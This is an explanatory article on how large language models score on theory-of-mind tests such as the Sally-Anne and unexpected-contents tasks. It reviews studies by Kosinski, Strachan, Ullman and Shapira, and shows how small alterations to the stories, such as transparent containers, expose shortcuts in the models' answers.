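# Why language models pass theory-of-mind tests and fail slightly altered ones, and what this shows about their grasp of intention

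## Belief tests and how they are given to a language model

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict and explain what they do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a person who watches a woman search through her purse and thinks "she wants her phone and believes it is in there." Psychologists often test this ability with short stories, each followed by a question about what a character thinks or will do. The stories work as plain text, so researchers can also give them to a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of writing to predict how a text continues.

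Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) found in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, scored at or near 100% on the standard false-belief stories. They also found that GPT models did poorly on slightly altered stories, such as when a transparent box replaced an opaque one, so the character could see what was inside. Researchers disagree about why this happens and what it implies about a model's grasp of other people's minds.

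Part of that grasp concerns intention, which is what an agent is trying to bring about, as opposed to what the agent merely foresees or causes by accident. Depending on intention, the same injury may be an accident or an attack, and the same false statement may be a mistake or a lie. Premack and Woodruff (1978), who introduced the term "theory of mind", thought purpose or intention was the state that people attribute most widely. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, infants of about a year already show some understanding of the difference between intentional and accidental actions. The stories that researchers give to language models nevertheless deal mainly with belief. Belief bears on intention, since telling a lie from a mistake requires some view of what the speaker believed, but a test of belief does not by itself show whether a model understands intention.

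### Why the tests use false beliefs

Premack and Woodruff wanted to know whether a chimpanzee has a theory of mind. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, videotapes of a human actor in a cage struggling to reach some bananas. Then they offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff proposed that she attributed to the actor a desire for the bananas and knowledge of how to get them. They also considered that Sarah might have seen similar sequences before and simply picked the photograph that completed the sequence on the screen. Sceptics now explain language models' successes in much the same way.

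The philosopher Daniel Dennett and several other commentators pointed out that a convincing test of whether someone understands beliefs must involve a false belief. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) illustrates this with an observer who knows that there is chocolate in a basket and sees someone looking for food. The observer can predict that the person will look in the basket without thinking about her beliefs, since the facts alone are enough for the right prediction whenever a belief is true. If the person wrongly believes the chocolate is somewhere else, she will look there, and an observer who considers only the facts will predict the wrong place.

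Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, suggested varying what another agent has seen of a situation, for example by having someone turn a key while he is not looking, and checking whether the chimpanzee's predictions change accordingly. He also warned, in a point that applies to every later test, that we can infer what an agent thinks from its behaviour only if we assume something about what it wants, and vice versa. The standard stories deal with this by giving the character an obvious wish, such as getting her marble back, and never varying it, so a child or a model can pass them all without working out what anyone wants.

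### The two classic tasks

Wimmer and Perner published the first false-belief task for children in 1983. In their unexpected-transfer story, a boy puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard and leaves. While he is away, someone moves it to a green cupboard. The child being tested has to predict where the boy will look when he comes back.

Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith acted out the best-known version with two dolls in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (1985). Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne takes the marble and hides it in her box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble. A child who points to the basket passes. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was in the beginning, to check that the child followed the story and that a wrong answer isn't due to poor memory.

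The experimenters then repeated the story with a new hiding place, the experimenter's pocket. Of 27 preschool children, with an average age of four years and five months, 23 passed both times. The paper was mainly about autism, and 16 of the 20 autistic children failed both times. On the second run, those 16 pointed to the pocket and never to the box, so they were pointing to the marble's real location rather than repeating an earlier answer or avoiding the basket.

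The unexpected-contents task comes from *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (Perner, Leekam and Wimmer, 1987). An experimenter shows a child a tube of Smarties, a brand of sweets, and asks what is in it. The child says Smarties, but the tube holds a pencil. The experimenter then asks what another person, who has not looked inside, will think is in the tube, or what the child first thought was in it. Three-year-olds tend to answer "a pencil" to both questions, even though they said "Smarties" a few seconds earlier. Perner and his co-authors compared their own explanation, that children of this age lack the concept of a false belief, with three others: that the children forget the facts, do not see why anyone would expect sweets, or misunderstand the question. In the written versions for language models, a character typically finds a bag or box whose label does not match its contents.

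Children usually start to pass both tasks at around age four. The age varies between communities, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that children everywhere shift from consistently wrong answers to consistently right ones, typically in the preschool years.

Bloom and German thought that psychologists were reading too much into failure on the Sally-Anne task. To pass, a child has to follow two characters, remember two locations, realise that Sally could not have seen the move, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. Three-year-olds also fail a task about an outdated photograph, which doesn't involve anyone's beliefs. So a child who fails the Sally-Anne task may still have the concept of belief. Bloom and German took success more seriously, saying that a two-year-old or a chimpanzee who passed would be "big news".

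That last judgement assumes that the test-taker has not seen the story before. Language models learn from published text, which probably includes many of the tests, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026) point out in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Strachan and colleagues suggest that setting aside one's own view of where the object is, the hard part for humans, may not be hard for a system that has no view of its own.

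### True-belief controls

In the Sally-Anne story, the right answer is also the place where Sally put the marble. Anyone who always names that place will pass, even without understanding what Sally believes. Such a rule is a shortcut, which gives right answers on familiar items without using the ability the test is meant to measure. The usual safeguard is a true-belief control, a closely matched story in which the character knows the facts, so the standard false-belief answer is wrong. In the simplest one, Sally stays in the room while Anne moves the marble, so Sally will look in the box.

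Researchers use the term "control" for different stories. Strachan and colleagues describe one in which the first character still leaves, but the second moves a different object. A test-taker who just repeats the last place in the story fails this control, but one who always names the first place passes, because the original object is still there.

| Rule for answering | Sally is away, Anne moves the marble | Sally watches Anne move the marble | Sally is away, Anne moves something else |
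|---|---|---|---|
| Name the place where the marble is now | wrong | right | right |
| Name the place where Sally first put it | right | wrong | right |
| Name the last place in the story | wrong | right | wrong |
| Whoever misses part of the scene searches in the wrong place; whoever sees it all searches in the right one | right | right | wrong |
| Work out where Sally believes the marble is | right | right | right |

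A tester needs all three stories to expose all four shortcuts. Even then, a model could answer every story correctly by naming the place where Sally last saw the marble. To expose that rule, the tester needs another story in which Sally learns of the move without seeing it, for instance because Anne phones her.

The rule about missing part of the scene comes from a debate about children. *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* calls it "perceptual access reasoning". The child notes that Sally was absent, concludes that she does not know, and predicts that she will search in the wrong place, without attributing a belief to her. Some evidence seems to favour this account. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, start from the odd finding that children begin to fail true-belief controls just when they master the false-belief task, as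 a child who relies on perceptual access might. The rival explanation is that the control question is so trivial that older children suspect a trick, and in some experiments the difficulty disappeared when the experimenters made the task less strange. *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, a reply to the psychologist William Fabricius, defends this second view. A failed control is therefore not decisive on its own, in children or in models, but a false-belief score without any control is much weaker evidence.

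A high score on such a test can be misleading, as Strachan and colleagues found when they gave several models a test of faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa comes round and calls them horrible. The key question is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, and the right answer to this question is no in every story. LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta and otherwise the weakest of the three main models in the study, beat the human participants, with a perfect score in all but one of its 15 runs. The researchers then wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker did not know, suggested that she did, or was neutral. Human participants changed their answers to match. LLaMA2-70B's answers did not differ reliably between the neutral version and the one that implied knowledge. Strachan and colleagues concluded that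 its perfect scores on the original test may have been illusory.

The curtains story comes close to testing intention, because an insult from someone who does not know the facts is an accident. But its question is only about what Lisa knows, and she could know that the curtains are new without wanting to hurt Jill.

### How a model takes the test

A child answers a belief test by pointing or speaking, while a language model produces probabilities. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Keller and Eisenmann explain that its final step assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of being the next one in the text. Testers can turn these probabilities into a test score in three ways.

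Testers can give the model the story and an unfinished sentence, "Sally will look for the marble in the", and compare the probabilities it assigns to "basket" and "box" as the next word. If "basket" gets 0.6 and "box" gets 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, then "basket" has 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%, of the probability shared by the two. This method is exact and repeatable, and it detects slight preferences as well as strong ones. But it limits the answer to a word or two, and a model may favour "box" because the word is more common, so careful testers also run the story with the containers swapped. The method also requires access to the probabilities, which a chat service may not provide.

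Another way is to have the model answer many times and count how often it gives each answer. The software adjusts the token probabilities by a setting called temperature, then picks each token at random according to the adjusted probabilities. At temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Temperatures below 1 exaggerate the model's preference. In the example above, "basket" is three times as likely as "box" at temperature 1. At 0.7, which Strachan and colleagues used for the LLaMA2 models, it is about 4.8 times as likely. Close to zero, the model writes "basket" practically every time, so the same model with the same underlying preference can score 75% or 100% depending on the temperature.

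The number of repetitions also limits what a score can show. Strachan and colleagues ran each test in 15 separate chats per model, treating each chat as a new participant because nothing carries over between chats. If a model's true rate of success on an item is 80%, the standard error with 15 independent answers is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 15), or about ten percentage points. More chats would reduce that error, but they would only give a more precise estimate of how one model answers these particular stories, and the false-belief test had seven. Within a chat, the model's input also included all the earlier items. On a test of irony, GPT-3.5 made more mistakes on the early items than on the later ones.

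The remaining method is to grade free answers, as psychologists do with people. This allows answers that no one anticipated, and the grader must decide how to score them. On the original faux pas question, GPT-4 scored well below the human participants. Nearly all of the GPT models' errors were answers saying that the story did not provide enough information, which the scoring protocol for humans counts as wrong. Of 349 responses, only two claimed that the speaker did know. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or did not know, GPT-4 got every item right, and on the three-version stories its answers shifted in the right direction. They concluded that the model could draw the inference but would not commit to it. The first score alone would have suggested that GPT-4 could not tell what the speaker knew.

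Reasoning models complicate all three methods. These are language models trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by rewarding good outputs, to write out intermediate steps before answering. On the Sally-Anne story, such a model might write that Sally left before Anne moved the marble, so she can't know about the move and will look in the basket. Keller and Eisenmann report that such steps improve results on various tasks involving logic and relations between things. The probability of "basket" straight after the question means little for these models, because the answer depends on steps the model has not yet written, and those steps can differ from run to run. Testers therefore usually let the model finish and score the final answer. They may also be able to read the steps, but a sound explanation of the Sally-Anne story is weak evidence by itself because psychology textbooks contain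 many such explanations.

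## The reported passes

Up to 2022, researchers mostly reported that language models failed theory-of-mind tests. Sap, LeBras, Fried and Choi subtitled their 2022 paper, *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, "On the Limits of Social Intelligence in Large LMs". Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, listed it among several studies in which models, including early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, struggled with simple tasks, but he reported that newer versions passed. He thought that nobody had built this ability into them, and that a model learning to predict human writing would benefit from keeping track of who believes what, because that writing is full of people with differing beliefs.

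### Kosinski's first results

Kosinski posted his paper in February 2023, before peer review. Research assistants who did not know his hypothesis wrote 40 new stories, so that none would be in the models' training data. Half were about unexpected contents and half about unexpected transfers. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside.

The model then completed three prompts, each in a fresh session at temperature zero. One concerned what was really in the bag. Another read "She believes that the bag is full of". Kosinski worried that the word "believes" might suggest a mistake, since there is little reason to mention a true belief, so he added a third: "She is delighted that she has found this bag. She loves eating". GPT-3-davinci-003, a version from November 2022, gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% after the "believes" prompt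 and 82% after the "delighted" prompt.

Each story also had a reversed version, with the popcorn and the chocolate swapped, and a model had to complete all six sentences correctly to get credit for the task. Davinci-003 solved 93% of the tasks, a result Kosinski compared to that of nine-year-old children.

Kosinski made two further checks with a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. When he shuffled the story's words at random, 10,000 times, davinci-003 solved only 11% of the shuffled versions, so it was not simply counting words. He also gave it the story one sentence at a time, adding a passage in which Mark moves the cat while John is watching and John puts it back. The probability it gave to John looking in the basket rose to 80% when John first put the cat there, fell to 10% when Mark moved it in front of him, and rose again when John put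 it back. It stayed high when Mark moved the cat in John's absence. Davinci-003 seemed to be following what John had seen, though this was only one story.

### The same models with true-belief controls

The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (Kosinski, 2024), appeared in the journal PNAS with a much stricter design. Each false-belief story now had three true-belief controls. For the story about the cat, they were:

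- John stays in the room and watches Mark move the cat.
- John is away, but Mark phones to say that the cat is now in the box, and John believes him.
- While John is away, Mark takes the cat out, plays with it and puts it back in the basket.

Each of the four stories also had a reversed version, making eight in total. Each of the eight came with two unfinished sentences, one about where the cat was and one about where John would look. A model had to get all 16 right to solve the task. A model that picked one of the two containers at random every time would succeed about once in 65,000 attempts.

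The table gives the share of tasks each model solved and the age of the children Kosinski compared it to. The middle column comes from a 2023 revision, made soon after GPT-4 was released.

| Model | February 2023, six sentences per task | Revision with GPT-4, six sentences per task | Final version, 16 sentences per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-davinci-002 (January 2022) | 70%, age seven | 70%, age six | 5% |
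| GPT-3-davinci-003 (November 2022) | 93%, age nine | 90%, age seven | 20%, below age three |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023) | not tested | not tested | 20%, below age three |
| GPT-4 (2023) | not tested | 95%, above age seven | 75%, age six |

Davinci-003's score fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski corrected the false-belief stories on reviewers' advice, and then to 20% when he added controls in which the characters knew the facts. It had solved 24 tasks after the corrections, but only eight of those with the controls included. GPT-4 did much better with the controls, solving 90% of the unexpected-contents tasks and 60% of the unexpected-transfer tasks.

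The ages are a rough guide at best. In February 2023 Kosinski gave 43% as the score of five-year-olds, but in the revision he gave it as the score of children aged three and a half. For the final version he took the children's scores from an analysis that pooled 178 studies, but children in such studies do not usually have to answer 16 questions correctly to get credit for one story. If a model completed each sentence correctly 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would solve only 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, of the tasks. To solve 75%, it would need to be right about 98% of the time. Real errors probably cluster in particular stories, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that a model can get most sentences right and still solve few tasks.

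Kosinski also found that models' scores on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.98, and he suggested that a single ability, such as detecting false beliefs, explained both. But the eleven models ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and a general improvement in language skill would produce the same correlation.

He thought some correct answers probably came from recalling similar stories or from unknown patterns in the language, and he left readers to decide whether the models had a theory of mind. But he argued that anyone who denies they have one must rethink the tests, as *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) recounts.

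### A wider set of tests

Kosinski tested only false beliefs. Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B five different tests and compared them with people, using 1,907 participants in total across the study's experiments. The tests covered false belief, faux pas, irony, hints (a friend who says that a room is hot may want someone to open the window) and the "strange stories", in which people say things they do not literally mean.

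People and all three models made almost no mistakes on the false-belief tests. GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and strange stories. GPT-3.5 matched people on hints and strange stories but did worse on irony, and LLaMA2-70B did worse than people on all three. The researchers also wrote new items with the same logic but different content for every test that was already public. GPT-4 did about as well on these, so it was probably not repeating memorised answers. In a separate control study, people also failed half of the altered false-belief stories that the GPT models had trouble with.

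LLaMA2-70B scored highest only on the faux pas test, where GPT-3.5 scored close to zero. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations for the GPT models' trouble. The models might be unable to infer what the speaker knew, might generate several possibilities without being able to rank them, or might identify the most likely one without committing to it. GPT-4 scored perfectly when asked which possibility was more likely, which supports the last explanation. GPT-3.5 also improved, though it still failed to recognise the faux pas in about 9% of items.

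A model that always attributes ignorance would also have scored 100%. The researchers wrote their six stories, each in three versions, to detect such a model. GPT-4 gave an unsure answer 42 out of 90 times for the neutral version, 6 out of 90 when the remark suggested ignorance, and 17 out of 90 when it suggested knowledge. LLaMA2-70B never gave an unsure answer.

LLaMA2-70B did take some notice of the story. It answered "did not know" more often when the remark suggested ignorance than when it was neutral. The evidence that it ignored hints that the speaker knew is not strong, since the data were less than twice as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. Its answers to another question are more telling. Asked whether anyone had said something they should not have said, LLaMA2-70B replied yes every single time, in all three versions:

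| Share who said that someone had made an offensive remark | Neutral version | Version suggesting that the speaker knew |
|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 88% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100% | 100% |

So LLaMA2-70B answered that every story contained an offence, and usually that the speaker had not known the remark would offend. Those answers are correct on the original test, where every story contains an unintended offence.

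### Comparisons with older children and adults

*Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 models with Dutch and international schoolchildren, 37 of them aged seven or eight and 36 aged nine or ten. The younger group took the Sally-Anne test, the strange stories and a harder story about nested beliefs. In that story, an ice cream man tells Sally that he is moving from the fountain to the swings. He also tells Anne, but Sally doesn't know this. The child is asked where Sally thinks Anne went to buy ice cream, and the correct answer is the fountain. The older group answered true-or-false questions about longer stories.

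The strange stories test understanding of intention more directly than a false-belief task does. In one, a girl who wanted a rabbit for Christmas gets books instead and says she is happy with them. The tester asks whether this is true and why she says it. A good answer is that she wants to spare her parents' feelings, so the test-taker has to say what the girl is trying to achieve. A model could still give this answer because it has learned that people in stories often say kind things about disappointing presents.

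For the Sally-Anne tests and the strange stories, the researchers used the original text, a version with new names and objects, and a new scenario based on the same idea. They also asked "Why?" and gave up to two of the three points on each item for the explanation. The instruction-tuned GPT models did best, and often better than the children. Instruction tuning is extra training, partly on people's ratings of answers, that teaches a model to follow requests. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, mostly failed, even though the researchers turned the questions into unfinished sentences for them and, on the Sally-Anne tests, gave them the right answer before asking for the reason.

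Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning rewards a model for taking the other person's perspective. This complicates Kosinski's account, in which the ability emerged from language learning alone, because davinci-003, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had all been instruction-tuned.

Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, wrote seven stories about events such as a surprise or an affair, with 20 statements for each. Half of the statements were true. Half were about facts, and the other half were about mental states nested up to six levels deep, counting the reader's own. For example, "I believe that you think that I imagine that you want me to believe" has five levels. The researchers collected 29,259 answers from people in Britain, each of whom judged one statement. For the models, they compared the probabilities assigned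 to "true" and "false".

| Share correct | Mental states, all levels | Five levels | Six levels | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 98% | 82% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 82% | 93% | 94% |
| Flan-PaLM | 84% | 77% | 71% | 94% |
| PaLM | 59% | 61% | 57% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 59% | 41% | 63% |

PaLM and Flan-PaLM are Google models of the same size with the same initial training, but only Flan-PaLM had instruction tuning. Flan-PaLM scored 25 percentage points higher than PaLM on questions about mental states and 34 points higher on questions about plain facts. Much of what instruction tuning added may therefore be the ability to answer true-or-false questions. PaLM's answers also depended on the order of the options in the question. It answered "true" 73% of the time when "true" came before "false" and 47% of the time when it came after.

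Street and colleagues counted a statement as correct for humans if most respondents got it right, so the 90% for humans is not an average person's score. They wrote in their 2024 abstract that GPT-4 exceeds adults at six levels, but by their own test its lead, 93% to 82%, was not statistically significant, whereas people's lead at five levels was. Each level had only 14 different statements, which the models answered under four conditions. The 2024 abstract also included the claim that the best models have "a generalised capacity for ToM". Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) dropped that phrase from the abstract of the journal version and wrote that the results may not carry over to more natural situations.

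### What a pass rules out

A pass shows that a model did not rely on the shortcuts that the test penalises, and those shortcuts differ a great deal between studies.

| Test | Shortcuts that fail | A shortcut that still works |
|---|---|---|
| Kosinski, first version | Always give the same word; name the real contents or location | Name what is on the label, or the place where the character put the object |
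| Kosinski, final version, transfer tasks | Also: name the first place; name the place where the character last saw the object; assume that an absent character is wrong | Name the last place that the character saw or heard about |
| Strachan and colleagues, original faux pas test | Say that the speaker knew, or that it is unclear | Always say that the speaker did not know |
| Van Duijn and colleagues, Sally-Anne tests | Name the real location | Name the first place, for one point out of three |
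| Street and colleagues | Always say "true" or always say "false" | Pick whatever sounds more plausible without the story |

Street and colleagues used equal numbers of true and false statements. Google's LaMDA answered "true" to all of them and got 50%. If all the statements had been true, it would have got a perfect score.

Kosinski's final version is the most demanding of the false-belief tests, but a model that names the last place John saw or heard about would still pass. In these stories, that is nearly the same as tracking what John believes. The two would differ if John had reason to think Mark was lying, and the model would then have to consider what Mark was trying to do. But the story states that John believes Mark and wants to play with the cat, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that a model can work out anyone's intention.

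A model might also pass by learning many associations between kinds of story and kinds of answer, instead of a single rule. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to PNAS about Kosinski's study. The people who write the training text and rate the answers have a theory of mind, and the model can copy its results. Pang and colleagues also say that developers have probably trained or engineered newer models to solve these tasks, but their only evidence is the sudden jump in scores.

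Kosinski accepts that models have read similar stories, and thinks this is how they would acquire theory of mind, much as children do. He also argues that a memorised solution is not enough, because the model has to adapt it to the controls and the reversed versions. This is a good argument against rote recall but a weaker one against learned associations, since "the character left" and "someone phoned him" are familiar cues that point to different answers.

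Pang and colleagues propose testing this with tasks that differ from published ones in their whole pattern, not just in names and objects. They also suggest keeping the familiar pattern but making the container transparent. A model that has only learned the pattern should then attribute a false belief to someone who can see what is inside.

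## Small changes to the story and the failures they caused

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) appeared in the same month as Kosinski's first paper. Ullman made four small changes to the story about the bag of popcorn and four to the story about the cat. The changes included the transparent container that Pang and colleagues later suggested. The model got the first question about belief wrong in all eight altered stories. Ullman called the model GPT-3.5, and *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* (Jones, Trott and Bergen, 2024) identifies it as text-davinci-003, the version that had solved 93% of Kosinski's original tasks.

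### Two kinds of small change

The word "trivial" in Ullman's title can describe two kinds of alteration. An answer-preserving alteration, such as renaming Sam to Priya, leaves the right answer as it was because the character still believes the label. A model that changes its answer has made a mistake. An answer-changing alteration, such as making the bag transparent, removes the reason for the old answer, so a model is wrong to repeat it.

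People often confuse changes that matter to the story with changes that don't. In one of Ullman's stories, a trusted friend tells Sam what is in the bag. This message is highly relevant to what Sam believes, and the model failed because its answer stayed the same. Yet Ullman concludes that the model is sensitive to "small irrelevant perturbations". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the success of leading models "brittle under simple perturbations of the test formats". That description would fit a model that fails when the layout changes, but it doesn't fit one that ignores a transparent bag. Keller and Eisenmann describe Ullman's changes more accurately, as modifications that remove the character's false belief.

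Suppose a tester writes ten versions of the popcorn story with new names and ten with a transparent bag. A model that always answers "chocolate" gets the first ten right and the other ten wrong. A model that picks "chocolate" or "popcorn" at random also gets about ten of the twenty right. A single score for "robustness" would hide the difference between the first model, whose answers are perfectly stable but don't depend on what Sam can see, and the second, whose answers don't depend on the story at all.

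Stronger models did fairly well when a change left the right answer the same. GPT-4 did about as well on Strachan and colleagues' new items as on the published ones. But the way a tester asks can matter. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024) gave models the same sample of 400 questions in several formats. The questions came from SocialIQa, a set about people's motives and reactions. Davinci-003 got 55% right when they compared the probabilities of the answers, 60% when it had to choose a letter, and 68% when they asked it to reason step by step first. GPT-4 fell from 79% to 72% with step-by-step reasoning.

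### Ullman's eight variations

Ullman used the same method as Kosinski. For the original popcorn story, davinci-003 assigned "chocolate" a 99% probability as what Sam believes is in the bag and 82% as what she loves eating. For the original cat story, it assigned "basket" a 98% probability both as where John thinks the cat is and as where he will look. The table shows the results after each change.

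| Change to the story | Right answer | Wrong answer to the first question | Same wrong answer to the second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | chocolate, 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | not chocolate | chocolate, 98% | 78% |
| A trusted friend has told Sam about the popcorn | popcorn | chocolate, 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | popcorn | chocolate, 87% | 63% |
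| The cat's containers are transparent | box | chest, 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | box | basket, 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John about moving the cat | box | basket, 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | box | basket, 99% | 54% |

In the transparent version of the popcorn story, Sam finds the bag and reads the label as before, but she can now see the popcorn. Davinci-003 still completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate". For the sentence about what she loves eating, it preferred "popcorn" by 58% to 36%. This was its only correct answer to the sixteen questions.

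In the next version the bag is opaque again, and Sam looks at the label but cannot read. The right answer is less clear because she cannot know what is in the bag. Ullman requires only that the model not conclude that she believes the bag contains chocolate. A careful reader might split the probability evenly between "chocolate" and "popcorn", or prefer some other word. Davinci-003 gave "chocolate" a probability of 98%, almost the same as when Sam could read.

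Ullman then added a friend to the story. Before Sam enters the room, the friend warns her not to go by the label, since what is inside is popcorn. Ullman also specified that Sam believes her friend and then reads the label. davinci-003 again answered "chocolate". Ullman admits that one could explain the answer away, for instance by supposing that Sam changes her mind or forgets what her friend said, but he thinks it simpler to conclude that the model does not reason reliably about beliefs.

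In the last and most extreme popcorn story, Sam puts the popcorn in the bag herself, writes the "chocolate" label, sticks it on, and then reads it. In other trials, the model's answer had depended heavily on whether the character read the label at the end of the story, and Ullman wrote this version to show how far the effect went. Davinci-003 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 87%.

Ullman first changed the cat story by replacing the basket with a glass chest and the box with a transparent plastic one. When John comes home, he can see the cat in the box, but davinci-003 answered that he thinks it is in the chest. The model made the same mistake when Ullman added that John looks carefully around the room, and when the containers were opaque but the cat's tail was sticking out of the box.

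Ullman got a similar result by changing "in" to "on". John puts the cat on the basket, and Mark later takes it off and puts it on the box. When John returns, he looks around the room, where the cat is in plain view. Davinci-003 gave a 97% probability to "basket" as the place where John thinks the cat is. Ullman notes that the fault may lie in the model's grasp of the scene, or of words such as "on", as well as in its grasp of beliefs.

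In the phone version, Mark calls John to say that he is going to move the cat to the box, and John believes him. The model got this wrong, and it made similar mistakes when John called Mark and asked him to move the cat, and Mark agreed. This story comes closer to testing a grasp of intention than the others do, because John can conclude that the cat is in the box only if he expects Mark to carry out the plan. But naming the last place John heard about would also have given the right answer, as in Kosinski's controls, and we cannot tell from the failure whether the model missed the plan, John's belief that Mark would carry it out, or both.

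The remaining variation keeps the original events, except that both men come back to the room, and asks about Mark. Mark put the cat in the box himself, so he should look there. When asked where Mark thinks the cat is, Davinci-003 assigned a 99% probability to "basket", its worst result on any of the eight stories. Ullman suggests that the training data may have contained so many stories like Sally-Anne that the model learned to predict that people look for things where they are not.

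In all eight stories, davinci-003 gave the wrong answer a lower probability on the second question than on the first. In the popcorn stories, this is partly because the second question already drew a weaker response in the original (82% against 99%), but that can't explain the cat stories, where both original figures were 98%. The first questions all contain "believes" or "thinks", while the second are about what Sam loves eating or where a man will look. Kosinski had worried that "believes" might hint at a mistake, and these results are consistent with that.

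On the second questions, the model also responded to some changes much more than to others. The figure for "chocolate" fell from 82% to 78% when Sam could not read, to 81% with her friend's advice, and to 36% when the bag was transparent.

### The double space

Ullman first reported that davinci-003 got both questions about the transparent bag wrong. He later traced the second error to an extra space before "Sam finds the bag" and corrected the report. With the extra space, "chocolate" got 53% and "popcorn" presumably got 39%, though the paper prints "chocolate" beside both figures. With a single space, "popcorn" got 58% and "chocolate" 36%.

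An extra space doesn't affect what Sam sees or wants, so this alteration preserved the correct answer, and the model was wrong to change its answer. The change also makes the one correct answer in the table weak evidence of understanding. The odds were about 1.6 to 1 in favour of "popcorn" with one space and 1.4 to 1 against it with two.

This kind of instability is unlikely to explain the wrong answer to the first question about the same story. On that question, "chocolate" got 95% and "popcorn" got a figure that rounds to zero, so the odds were at least 190 to 1. The extra space changed the odds on the second question by a factor of about 2.2, and a change of that size on the first would have left "chocolate" far ahead.

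Ullman's results show that davinci-003 could fail in these ways, but not how often it did. He tested one main story for each change and did not list every version he tried. Jones and colleagues point out that he did not test people on the stories or apply the changes to a larger set of items. Ullman argues that a few such failures should outweigh many successes, just as they would if we were judging whether a machine could multiply.

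### A larger set of altered stories

Shapira and colleagues set out to measure how common the failures were. The Clever Hans in their title was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but relied on subtle hints from his owner. They wrote up to four altered versions of each of Kosinski's 40 original stories, following Ullman's changes. For the stories about labels, they also wrote true-belief controls in which the label is accurate. In one, Mark comes into a room looking for beer and finds a bottle of beer labeled "beer". One researcher wrote each new version and another checked it.

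The finished set had 183 stories, 110 about unexpected contents and 73 about unexpected transfers. Each came with one question about the facts and two about the character's belief. The models first saw an example from a different set that showed them the format, then chose between answers at temperature zero. The scores below are for the transfer stories, averaged over the two belief questions. Davinci-002 is the older GPT-3 model that had solved 70% of Kosinski's original tasks.

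| Transfer stories | Davinci-002 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original false-belief stories | lower than GPT-4 | 97.5% |
| Someone the character trusts tells him about the move | lower than GPT-4 | 83.3% |
| The question is about the person who moved the object | 93.8% | 68.8% |
| Transparent containers | 66.7% | 0% |
| "On" instead of "in" | 71.4% | 0% |

GPT-4's score of 0% means it chose the wrong container every time, whereas guessing would score about 50%. Davinci-002's higher scores on these stories don't show that it understood transparency. They are not far above chance, and a model with a weaker tendency to give the standard false-belief answer will make fewer mistakes when that answer is wrong. The 73 stories are split into five groups, averaging about 15 each, so a single story changes a group's score by six or seven percentage points. That is more than the difference between 67%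 and 71%, but far less than the difference between either score and 0%.

On the stories about labels, nearly all models from davinci-002 onwards did well when the label was accurate. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse than earlier models when the character could not read the label or had written it. Shapira and colleagues contradict themselves about transparent containers in this task, listing them among both the changes that newer models handled better and those they handled worse. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, give the score for transparent containers as 18.8% for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They repeated the test on 14 of the scenarios, collecting 20 answers to each at temperature 1, and got 22% for GPT-3.5 and 20% for GPT-4.

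Pi and colleagues' result at temperature 1 is better evidence that the models gave the wrong answer a much higher probability than the right one. Shapira and colleagues concluded that the models were confident because they gave similar answers each time, but at temperature zero, repeated answers agree even when one is only slightly more probable than the other.

Over the whole set, davinci-003 answered every question correctly for 61% of the stories, GPT-4 for 57% and GPT-3.5 for 42%. In Kosinski's final study, GPT-4 had done far better than davinci-003, solving 75% of tasks compared with 20%. Kosinski's controls mostly state what John saw or heard, while many of the stories Shapira and colleagues added require the reader to infer what a character can see or read. GPT-4 was much better than davinci-003 at the first kind of story, but this did not help it with transparent containers.

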